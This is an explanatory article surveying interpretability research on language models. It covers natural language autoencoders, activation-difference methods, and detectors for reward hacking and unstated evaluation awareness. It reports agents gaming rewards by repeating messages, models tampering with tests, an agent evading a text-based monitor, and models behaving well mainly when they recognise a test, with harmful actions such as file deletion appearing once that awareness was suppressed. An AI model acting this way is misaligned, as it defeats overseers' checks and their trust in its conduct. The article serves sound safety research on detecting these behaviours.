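An NLA also lets researchers intervene on the model by editing text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed words about rabbits in the NLA's description to words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

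The main practical limit is compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Reading one activation means generating about 500 tokens (word pieces), so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, let alone a whole training run. Each NLA also reads only one layer. So far, researchers have used NLAs for targeted tasks, such as estimating unstated evaluation awareness, investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and explaining odd transcripts.

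### From Russian answers to untranslated data

In some training environments, early versions of the model switched languages even though the whole prompt was in English. For example, the model replied in Russian to a despairing late-night message from someone drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. An obvious guess is that the word "vodka" suggested a Russian user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the first readings, which came from an "activation oracle", apparently an early version of the NLA. At the word "next", seven words before "vodka", the output included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", still before "vodka", the output described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. A feature for Russia in a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool, also became active at "next", so the Russian theme is unlikely to be an artefact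 of the verbaliser.

The researchers then read every token of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for language names. The language of the eventual answer came up persistently, long before the model began to answer, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

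The fixation was so early and persistent that the researchers suspected a specific fault. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to example prompts. Some examples may have begun as foreign-language conversations, with a processing step that translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model would then do better in training by inferring each user's original language from slight oddities in the English. The researchers later found training data matching this description. The artifact is the link between traces of translation in the prompt and the language of the answer, and the shortcut is to answer in the language inferred from those traces.

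Researchers noticed the odd answers, formed a hypothesis from the readings, and confirmed it in the training data. The match is strong evidence because the hypothesis was specific and came before the discovery of the faulty examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the data as the cause of the switching. Neither account reports retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would have shown how much of the switching they caused.

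Interpretability was not strictly necessary, since a simple program that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its answer could have found the faulty pairs. But someone would have had to think of running it. The readings gave a reason to, although the Russian answers alone might eventually have been reason enough.

### Memorised answers and scenarios

The appendix by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes a second case, which they call "answer thrashing". On some maths problems during training, the model kept working out one answer and writing another. In Anthropic's example, it calculated a triangle's area as 24 but repeatedly wrote 48. It remarked "I keep writing 48 by accident" and finally submitted 48.

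This time the researchers suspected the cause before they used the NLA. They had often seen the behaviour on problems with a wrong answer key, and on this problem training had given a higher reward for answering 48. The internal evidence showed how the wrong key had affected the model. An attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it, linked the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The NLA's description of one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

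The model had probably memorised the answer together with the problem, because a calculation error could not explain a feature that was active before the calculation began. Here the model had learned the incorrect answer key, whereas in the generated terminal task with the wrong decimal places, an incorrect key only prevented the agent from getting its reward.

The readings support this diagnosis, but someone still has to solve the problem to know that the answer key is wrong. Developers could look for other wrong answer keys without interpretability, by flagging problems where the model repeatedly calculates a different answer from the stored one. Searching by feature would probably be less precise. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active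 in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes.

Readings of a model's activations can also point to training data that no longer visibly affects its output. An older model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes mentioned instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment, when a prompt resembled that experiment. Anthropic believes the model had trained on transcripts released with the study. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also mentioned such instructions occasionally. When Anthropic repeated the prompt with the final version, the output did not mention them, but descriptions of the model's activations still mentioned Jones Foods, and often December 2024, the month the study appeared.

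### Which claims to believe

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that claims by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 are plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. In the rhyme test, it quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

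Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore follow a few rules:

- They read descriptions for themes and not for single claims.
- They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because such claims are true more often.
- They compare claims about the prompt with the prompt itself.
- They look for support from a different method before relying on a finding.

The language-switching case satisfies all of these rules. "Russian" was a theme, it recurred across the transcript, nothing in the prompt explained it, and both the separate feature and the training data supported it. But the researchers could test the rules only on claims about the input text, which they could check. Claims about what a model believes or intends may be either less reliable or more reliable than those.

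The token at which an NLA description makes a claim also matters. In one test, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that comes to 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. NLA descriptions mentioned deception at the token where the model gave the answer, but not before it. An attribution graph showed that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and relied on that result more than on the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive.

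#### A good reconstruction can come from a false description

When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones lowered the reconstruction score more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the criterion itself, because reconstruction can succeed whenever a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, even if the description isn't true of it.

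*How robust are natural language autoencoders* demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One NLA had a normal warm start, and another started from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% after the warm start, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The second NLA may have scored so well because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still scored 0.67.

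The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims despite a lower score of 0.61. The result therefore doesn't show that the Russian readings were a fluke, but it does mean the score is no evidence for them. In a more encouraging companion test, the experimenters ended every warm-start summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, so the verbaliser does not simply repeat whatever its first examples contained.

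The exact meaning of a description may matter less for tracing a data fault than Šekrst and Geld's argument suggests. The activation at "next" might have represented a Russian user, a translated text or an intention to answer in Russian. Any of the three would have been a reason to check how the training data handled languages.

Others have proposed changes to the training. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* argues that the reward does not penalise a false claim if the reconstructor can use it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training the verbaliser with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones.

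### Comparing activations before and after training

If developers have kept a copy of the model from before a stage of training, they can ask more directly what that stage changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with a method they call the activation difference lens. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they average the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

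$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big]$$

They then interpret this difference in two main ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and see which words the model produces. Second, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its activations while it answers an unrelated prompt.

Steering produced text much like the fine-tuning data. One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Another model had been trained only on number sequences that induce a fondness for cats, though someone reading them would see only numbers. When steered, it wrote that the barista served "cozy cat coffee".

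Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models that researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or keeping a word secret. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained on, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required specifics. The percentages in the table are shares of the test models.

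| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the difference lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the difference lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without it | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped far more than extra conversation with the models. Even so, the agent usually recovered the subject of the training data but not its details. Agents without the lens did well on the models with a secret word, because those models openly revealed that they had trained on a guessing game.

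#### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every example in a narrow training set shares a subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

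$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

This swap made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it made predictions on ordinary text better, as the explanation implies. In the third, swapping activations along unrelated directions was also disruptive, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive.

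If overfitting is the cause, more varied data should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to 40,000 documents that taught false facts. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting. Mixing sometimes also made the models learn the false facts less well. This was clearest in the smallest Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

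Deliberately built test models are therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will work on a commercial model, because their uniform training data leaves artificially strong traces. A translation fault in the varied data used to train Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the mixed condition, in which the agent failed.

An investigator could use the same effect by training a copy of a model on a single suspect environment and comparing its activations before and after. The difference should show what all the tasks in that environment have in common. This would include both the intended subject and any artifact, and the investigator would have to judge which is which. An artifact that links a cue, such as the number of rules in the logic puzzles, to an answer might cancel out in the average and not appear.

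#### Describing the difference in words

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* by giving the verbaliser the difference between two models' activations. For models with a secret word, the descriptions named the word in most cases, although the prompts never hinted at it. They also counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of the other test models. "Book" appeared frequently for all of them, so its appearance for the model whose secret word was "book" was weak evidence that the method had detected the secret.

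On three models trained on bad advice, the average grade was 3.55 for the difference lens, 3.18 for activation oracles that answer specific questions, 2.67 for the NLA, and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The NLA's descriptions often began with a label for genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and the judging agent took that label for the main finding. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for unseen test models based on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for those based on Gemma-3-12B.

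An NLA trained on one version of a model usually remained usable after light fine-tuning. It failed on a version trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, so comparing a model before and after a long stage of training may require a new NLA.

Anthropic compared checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 by looking at which sparse autoencoder features rose or fell most in activity during the later stages of training. Many of the changes matched the purpose of the training. For instance, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in environments that teach honesty. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became significantly more active across a broad range of test transcripts, and the system card does not explain why.

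## Scanning reinforcement learning runs of language-model agents

Training a language-model agent by reinforcement learning produces thousands of rollouts, and in a long game each one can run to 50,000 tokens. Developers can't read them all, and the reward curve doesn't show how the agent earned its reward. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find how the rollouts changed during training. This helped them find an agent that collected reward by repeating its messages, and a second behavior that earned no reward.

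### The game and its rewards

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control major powers and compete for territory. In the "full-press" version they also negotiate, and they are free to break their promises. The agent was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model. It played through tools that list legal orders, send messages, write diary notes and end the current phase. Games lasted ten phases, with at most 40 turns in each. The reward had four parts:

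- 1.0 for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) gained, and −1.0 for each one lost;
- 0.2 for each centre above the starting number;
- 0.02 for each message sent in a movement phase, with a penalty of 0.05 in other phases;
- −0.1 for a malformed tool call.

With the message bonus, sending 50 messages earns as much reward as capturing a supply centre. An agent that sent one message on every turn of a 40-turn phase would collect 0.8 for its messages, regardless of their content.

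The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts from the same starting conditions and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. With 16 attempts per group, attempt i receives

$$A(\tau_i) = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R(\tau_j)$$

where R is the total reward of a rollout τ. Everything the agent did in a rollout shares this one number. Yan and colleagues had two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it stopped improving. Each had 25 steps of eight groups, which makes 6,400 rollouts in total. Most of the analysis used a sample of 900 from the successful run.

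### Reading rollouts through another model's features

The researchers fed the text of each rollout to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which of about 262,000 autoencoder features became active at each token. They kept only the text that the agent had written and left out the prompts and the tools' replies. In one version of the method, they added up each feature's activation over a rollout and correlated the total with the training step:

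$$s_k(\tau) = \sum_{t} f_k(t), \qquad \rho_k = \text{Spearman}\big(s_k(\tau),\ \text{step}(\tau)\big)$$

Here f<sub>k</sub>(t) is the activation of feature k at token t. A high ρ<sub>k</sub> means the agent wrote more of whatever feature k responds to as training progressed. Other versions used the average or maximum activation instead of the sum, or only whether the feature was active at all. About 60% of features had a positive correlation, possibly because rollouts grew longer, which would raise the sum for many features at once. A positive correlation by itself therefore means little.

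A language model then used examples to name the most strongly correlated features and rated how much each one revealed about the agent. Single features were often too narrow to be useful, so the researchers discarded the uninformative ones and had a model group the rest into what they call meta-features. For example, the model combined four features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. For comparison, a second pipeline did not use the autoencoder. One language model summarised each rollout and then each training step, and another proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

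Gemma's features describe the agent's text rather than its activations, so they cannot detect a reason for a move that leaves no trace in the agent's writing. This makes the method closer to a behavioural test than to the readings of Claude Opus 4.6. For example, the Diplomacy agent wrote to other players in French, Italian and other languages more often as training went on, and Gemma's features detected this but did not show the cause. When Claude switched languages, the researchers read the model's own activations and learned that it was inferring a foreign user from the prompt.

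Using another model has the advantage of working on any text. Yan and colleagues trained their agent through an outside company's service and needed only the rollouts to analyse the agent.

### Repeated messages, repeated diary entries and a missing tool call

One of the features that became more active during the successful run responded to duplicate messages, which did not surprise the researchers given the bonus. While reading these rollouts by hand, they noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, for which it received no reward. A second feature tracked the diary entries, and its activity correlated closely with that of the first. Keyword matching confirmed both patterns.

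The duplicate messages are plain reward hacking, and a suspicious reader of the reward function could have predicted them. The diary entries are more interesting because nothing in the reward function would lead a reader to expect them. Yan and colleagues describe them as reward hacking that overflowed into a similar action. GRPO could have caused this. If rollouts with many repeated messages score above average, training reinforces everything in those rollouts, including any repeated notes. The agent may also have learned a general tendency to repeat itself. The study did not train another agent without the message bonus, which would show whether the diary habit depends on it.

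The second finding came from comparing the two runs, whose rewards were indistinguishable until step 9. At each step, the researchers fitted a classifier on 20 features to tell which run a rollout came from. Its AUROC reached 0.8 at step 6 and was almost perfect after step 9. Most of this signal came from one feature that responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase. This feature changed sharply from step 6 in the successful run but stayed flat in the other.

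A warning three steps ahead would be useful in a 25-step run, but the researchers knew which run had failed when they chose the features, and any two runs will differ in some way. They would need a third run to learn whether the feature predicts failure. Counting calls to the tool would probably have given the same warning, if someone had thought to do it.

#### Bugs in the environment

Most of the leads about the environment itself came from the summaries. They described an agent that was confused when the game's phase and state did not match, and that struggled with the order-submission tool. They also reported invalid support orders, although those may only show that the agent misunderstood the rules. The autoencoder pipeline contributed one group of features, for tool errors, failed validation and environment bugs. These features became less active during training.

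This is a small yield, given that the researchers instructed the labelling model to give its highest scores to features that revealed bugs. Part of the reason may be that they excluded tool replies, where error messages normally appear, so a feature could respond only to what the agent wrote about an error. They also did not trace any of these leads to a particular fault in the game's code. To find artifacts, it would make sense to run the same analysis on the environment's side of the rollout.

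### Whether the hypotheses help anyone

Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses in three ways. First, three developers of the environment rated whether each hypothesis was helpful. Next, three language models received two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and judged which came later, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis passed if the hint improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Finally, 32 volunteers did much the same task.

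| Source of hypotheses | Mean helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Passed with language-model judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 (45%) | not tested |
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |

The 90% figure mostly measures whether a reader can recognise a feature from its description. For a behaviour that was supposed to increase, the researchers drew the late passage from places where the feature was active and the early passage at random. A judge who is told that talk of Napoleon increases will then pick the passage about Napoleon and be right, even if such talk was just as common at the start. When the researchers drew both passages at random, the average gain from feature-based hypotheses fell from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points. The small drop is reassuring, though both gains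 are modest.

The short passages put the summaries at a disadvantage, because a 250-token passage is too short to show that an agent proposes a pact while planning to attack its partner. The developers, who did not have to apply the hypotheses to such passages, rated the summaries highest.

Without a hint, volunteers answered correctly about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The hint about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised this to 100%, and the one about imperial role-play raised it to 83%. The hint about foreign languages lowered it to 20%, although the same idea had helped the language-model judges a great deal. Several of the pairs contained no foreign language. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because the 277 responses were spread over 18 of them.

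The two hypotheses about tool errors did especially badly with volunteers. The one from the autoencoder lowered accuracy by 23 points, and the one from the summaries lowered it by 48 points, to zero. Both described something that became rarer during training. Only one other hypothesis did so, and it lowered accuracy by 28 points. People may find it hard to use a hint about something that should be missing from the later passage. If so, this is a problem for finding faults in an environment, because an agent often learns to avoid faults that lower its reward, and signs of those faults then become rarer.

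### What the autoencoder added

A search for repeated text would have found both the duplicate messages and the tool for ending a phase without Gemma, using less compute and giving more exact results. The autoencoder contributed a list of things worth checking that nobody had to name first. Even so, a person had to follow up a feature by reading the rollouts to find the diary entries.

More broadly, Yan and colleagues point out that earlier work on sparse autoencoders had rarely tested whether the features are accurate, reliable or useful. They cite Heap and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which obtained interpretable features from transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

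That result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a readable feature as evidence of what a network has learned. It matters less for the Diplomacy study, which uses the features only to tag text and makes no claim about how Gemma works. For that purpose, the relevant comparison is with tagging methods that need less compute. Yan and colleagues did compute keyword counts and text embeddings, which broadly agreed with the features, but they did so to check features they had already found. It remains unclear whether another approach, such as clustering the embeddings, would have found the same behaviours.

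The method also did poorly on individual features. More than half failed the test with language-model judges, and the researchers found many uninformative until they were grouped. The 90% result is therefore partly due to the language model that did the grouping.

### Detecting reward hacking from the agent's own activations

Several studies from 2026 read the activations of the agent itself. Most train a detector, which needs examples of reward hacking, and these can be hard to get. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an arithmetic task in which they could also tamper with the check, and only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The others first had to be fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. The usual quality filter had kept the cheating solutions because they passed the check. Two of the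 larger models then came to cheat in 80–90% of attempts at their peak.

Researchers tend to plant reward hacking in models, and a detector trained on planted examples may miss reward hacking that arises by itself. It may also learn something about how the examples were planted. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier on autoencoder features to tell the two copies apart. On unseen models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against a language model's verdicts. These are good scores, but the classifier could be using any difference between the two datasets, not only the reward hacking.

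#### Cheating with permission

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by taking all their examples from one model. They collected 173,561 rollouts in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems, with prompts that allowed it to cheat. Under a neutral prompt, it cheated in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. A language model labelled 136,900 rollouts by examining the final code and tests. A fixed rule labelled the rest as not cheating because they had failed the visible tests without changing them. The detector gives every token a score from the activations in two layers and averages the eight highest scores. The main measure is the AUROC within each problem, averaged over problems, so the detector can't improve its result by identifying problems that are easy to cheat on.

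The detector scored 0.987 on new problems. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished code and no activations scored 0.985, and combining the activations with the code features gave 0.997. The code classifier was slightly better when the agent could edit the tests, and the activations were better when it could not. The labels came from the finished files, which may inflate the code classifier's score. Still, the result resembles the one in Diplomacy, where a plain text search did nearly everything the features did. One advantage of the activations is that they are available early, and the detector already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn.

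The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of detector. When the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on labels that treated failed cheating attempts as honest work scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, mostly worse than chance. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the tests as much as on the agent, so a detector trained to recognise only successful cheating partly learns the weaknesses of that environment.

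The detectors scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on held-out rollouts whose prompts did not permit cheating. In a different coding environment, one version scored 0.917, but the version that had done best in cross-validation fell to 0.634. Nobody could have predicted from the original data which version would do better there. Jiang and colleagues conclude that anyone who moves a detector to a new environment has to measure its accuracy there.

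#### Preparing a detector before the hacking starts

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested whether a detector trained on texts written by another model transfers to hacking that developed during reinforcement learning. Their base model, GPT-OSS-20B, almost never hacked. They had another language model write three kinds of text: solutions that exploit a fault in the tests, solutions that consider an exploit and reject it, and solutions that never mention one. Without the second kind, the detector might respond to any mention of an exploit. They ran these texts through the base model and trained the detector on the resulting activations.

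The detector compresses the activations so far, h<sub>1:t</sub>, into a short list of numbers z<sub>t</sub>. Its training combines two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\big\lVert T(z_t) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert_1}_{\text{predict the next state}} + \;\lambda\, \underbrace{\ell(z_t, y_t)}_{\text{recognise hacking}}$$

Here T is a small network that predicts the next list from the current one, y<sub>t</sub> marks whether the passage shows hacking, ℓ measures the error in recognising it, and λ sets the balance. (The formula shows one token; training averages over many.)

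The researchers then froze the detector and applied it to a version of the model that hacked often after 360 steps of reinforcement learning in a faulty coding environment. Across 553 responses, it separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms, though ten of those responses contained reasoning about an exploit. A linear probe trained on the same material did worse.

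This is the best evidence so far that a detector developed on planted examples can also catch hacking that emerges in training. The hacking was not wholly spontaneous, though, because the prompt described the environment's faults and told the model not to exploit them, and the synthetic texts depicted the same kinds of exploit. The detector picked up faults that its makers already knew about, and the study doesn't show that it would detect a new one.

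Ustaomeroglu and Qu also checked that the score reflects something that affects the model's behaviour. Whenever the score was high while the model was writing, they nudged its activations towards a lower score. On 64 problems, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero, and the model still solved all 12 problems it had previously solved honestly. However, more responses ended without an answer.

Another version of the method, trained without labels for hacking, is better suited to searching for unknown artifacts. The researchers grouped its states into clusters, and a language model named each cluster from excerpts. Some clusters corresponded to mathematical reasoning, others to thinking about the evaluator or writing an exploit. On average, the model's states began to resemble the hacking clusters before the first passage a judge marked as hacking. An investigator could look for clusters about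 the evaluator and read the rollouts where they occur. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have not tested how well this version works as a detector.

#### A direction from ordinary sentences

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) derived a "shortcut" direction d without using any examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on everyday subjects, in which only one sentence of each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs. They scored a rollout with activation h by its projection h · d. They then trained two small models on programming problems and gave them write access to the tests without mentioning it in the prompt.

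Both models learned to tamper with the tests, and the shortcut score rose as they did. The score stayed flat in runs without write access, so reinforcement learning alone does not raise it. It separated hacking rollouts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. Since the sentences had nothing to do with code, the direction can't have picked up the wording of a particular exploit. But this tampering is also obvious from the code, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction would catch cases a reader would miss.

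The same study found, without using interpretability, that the models first tried to tamper, failed, went back to honest attempts, and returned to tampering when honest work earned too little reward. On easier problems, one of the two models never returned to tampering. The mix of difficulties that a generator produces can therefore determine whether a fault in the tests shows up in the rollouts.

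#### Training against a detector

Penalising an agent for whatever a detector flags can make the detector unreliable. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a classifier based on word frequencies. By step 240, its score on the agent's own passing rollouts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent was still cheating but had mostly stopped writing comments in its code. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheating. When they based the penalty on an activation detector and gave it enough weight, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate. The classifier with 22 code features also remained accurate over the same period, so activation detectors aren't the only ones that can resist evasion.

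Activation detectors can also stop working when an agent is trained against them. In one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, the penalty acted directly on the model's weights through the detector. After 720 steps, the original detector no longer flagged known examples of hacking. When the detector was used only to adjust the reward, it still flagged nearly all of them. An investigator looking for faults in an environment would do well to keep a detector that has never influenced the agent's training.

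## Checking whether a model recognises that its environment is simulated

A safety scenario for a language-model agent might consist of emails from an invented company, a plan to replace the agent, and a maintenance window in which nobody will log deleted files. These details seldom occur together in a real office. The emails' stock phrasing and the convenient chance to delete files unnoticed are artifacts, because they come from how someone built the scene and not from what it is meant to teach. A model could learn to behave well when it meets these signs and differently when it doesn't. If every training scene contains the signs, this model earns the same reward as one that always behaves well, just as the two policies in CoinRun earned the same reward. Researchers could expose the CoinRun shortcut by moving the coin, but the people who build an agent's training scenes often build its tests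 too, with similar tools, so the tests contain the same signs and the model passes. A behavioural test would need a scene without those signs to reveal the difference.

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its situation is a test, by counting how often the model mentions it, but this count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up testing unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

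### Features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an early search for signs that a model recognises a simulation without saying so. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model and looked for features that became more active between an early stage of post-training and the final version. One test set consisted of "honeypots", synthetic scenes that tempt an agent to do something harmful for its own benefit. The feature whose activity increased most on these scenes responded to fake or suspicious content, and it also showed the largest increase on a test of research sabotage. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

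For the honeypots, the researchers measured the feature's activity only on the prompts, so it can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about testing. The honeypots closely resemble scenes that Anthropic had used in training. This fits the idea that training on invented scenes made their artificiality more prominent inside the model, but comparing two snapshots can't show which data caused the change. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition later became more salient.

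To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to fiction or testing. Without suppression, the model mentioned testing in over 80% of responses to 100 honeypots and never took the harmful action. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention testing much less, and suppressing some of them also led it to take harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the network.

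With suppression, harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent on the research sabotage test but stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. Even the highest rate on the honeypot tests was lower than that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which acted harmfully about 11% of the time without any suppression. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, but not all of it.

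Suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case, the altered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. Anthropic therefore also examined 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot without suppression. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance.

The researchers found no evidence that the model was trying to deceive them. They suggest that recognising a test may simply remind it of its ethical principles. The altered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in that later model, where suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

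### Measuring unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness of being tested with an NLA, whose descriptions are often wrong in their details. They obtained a description for each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 97%.

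Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned being in a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and under 1% for ordinary chats on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned testing.

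These percentages depend on the number of tokens. If each token independently has a chance p of a positive grade, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

If tokens were independent, a result of 16% from reading 50 tokens would correspond to a per-token probability p of only about 0.35%, and reading 100 tokens would raise the result to about 29%. Tokens in one transcript aren't independent, but the example shows that the result depends on how many tokens are read, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

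Ordinary chats are also a weak comparison for a coding test. A set of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a closer one. Two of them (4%) were counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected in three situations:

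- **Tests and real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than in real use.
- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction derived from a prompt about testing. On all six evaluations, the measure rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

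One realism edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a request from a user who has just made a compound in the lab and asks which of four substances the data fit. The edit makes the request more believable, but it also removes the exam format, so a lower reading could come from either change. Steering shows that the readings respond when researchers add a representation of testing to the model, but it doesn't show what normally produces that representation.

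The NLA measure also missed awareness that the model's responses stated explicitly. In a scene that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the responses mentioned testing more often than the measure detected it. This may be partly because the measure sampled only fifty tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not refer to a test.

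### Recognising a format or recognising a test

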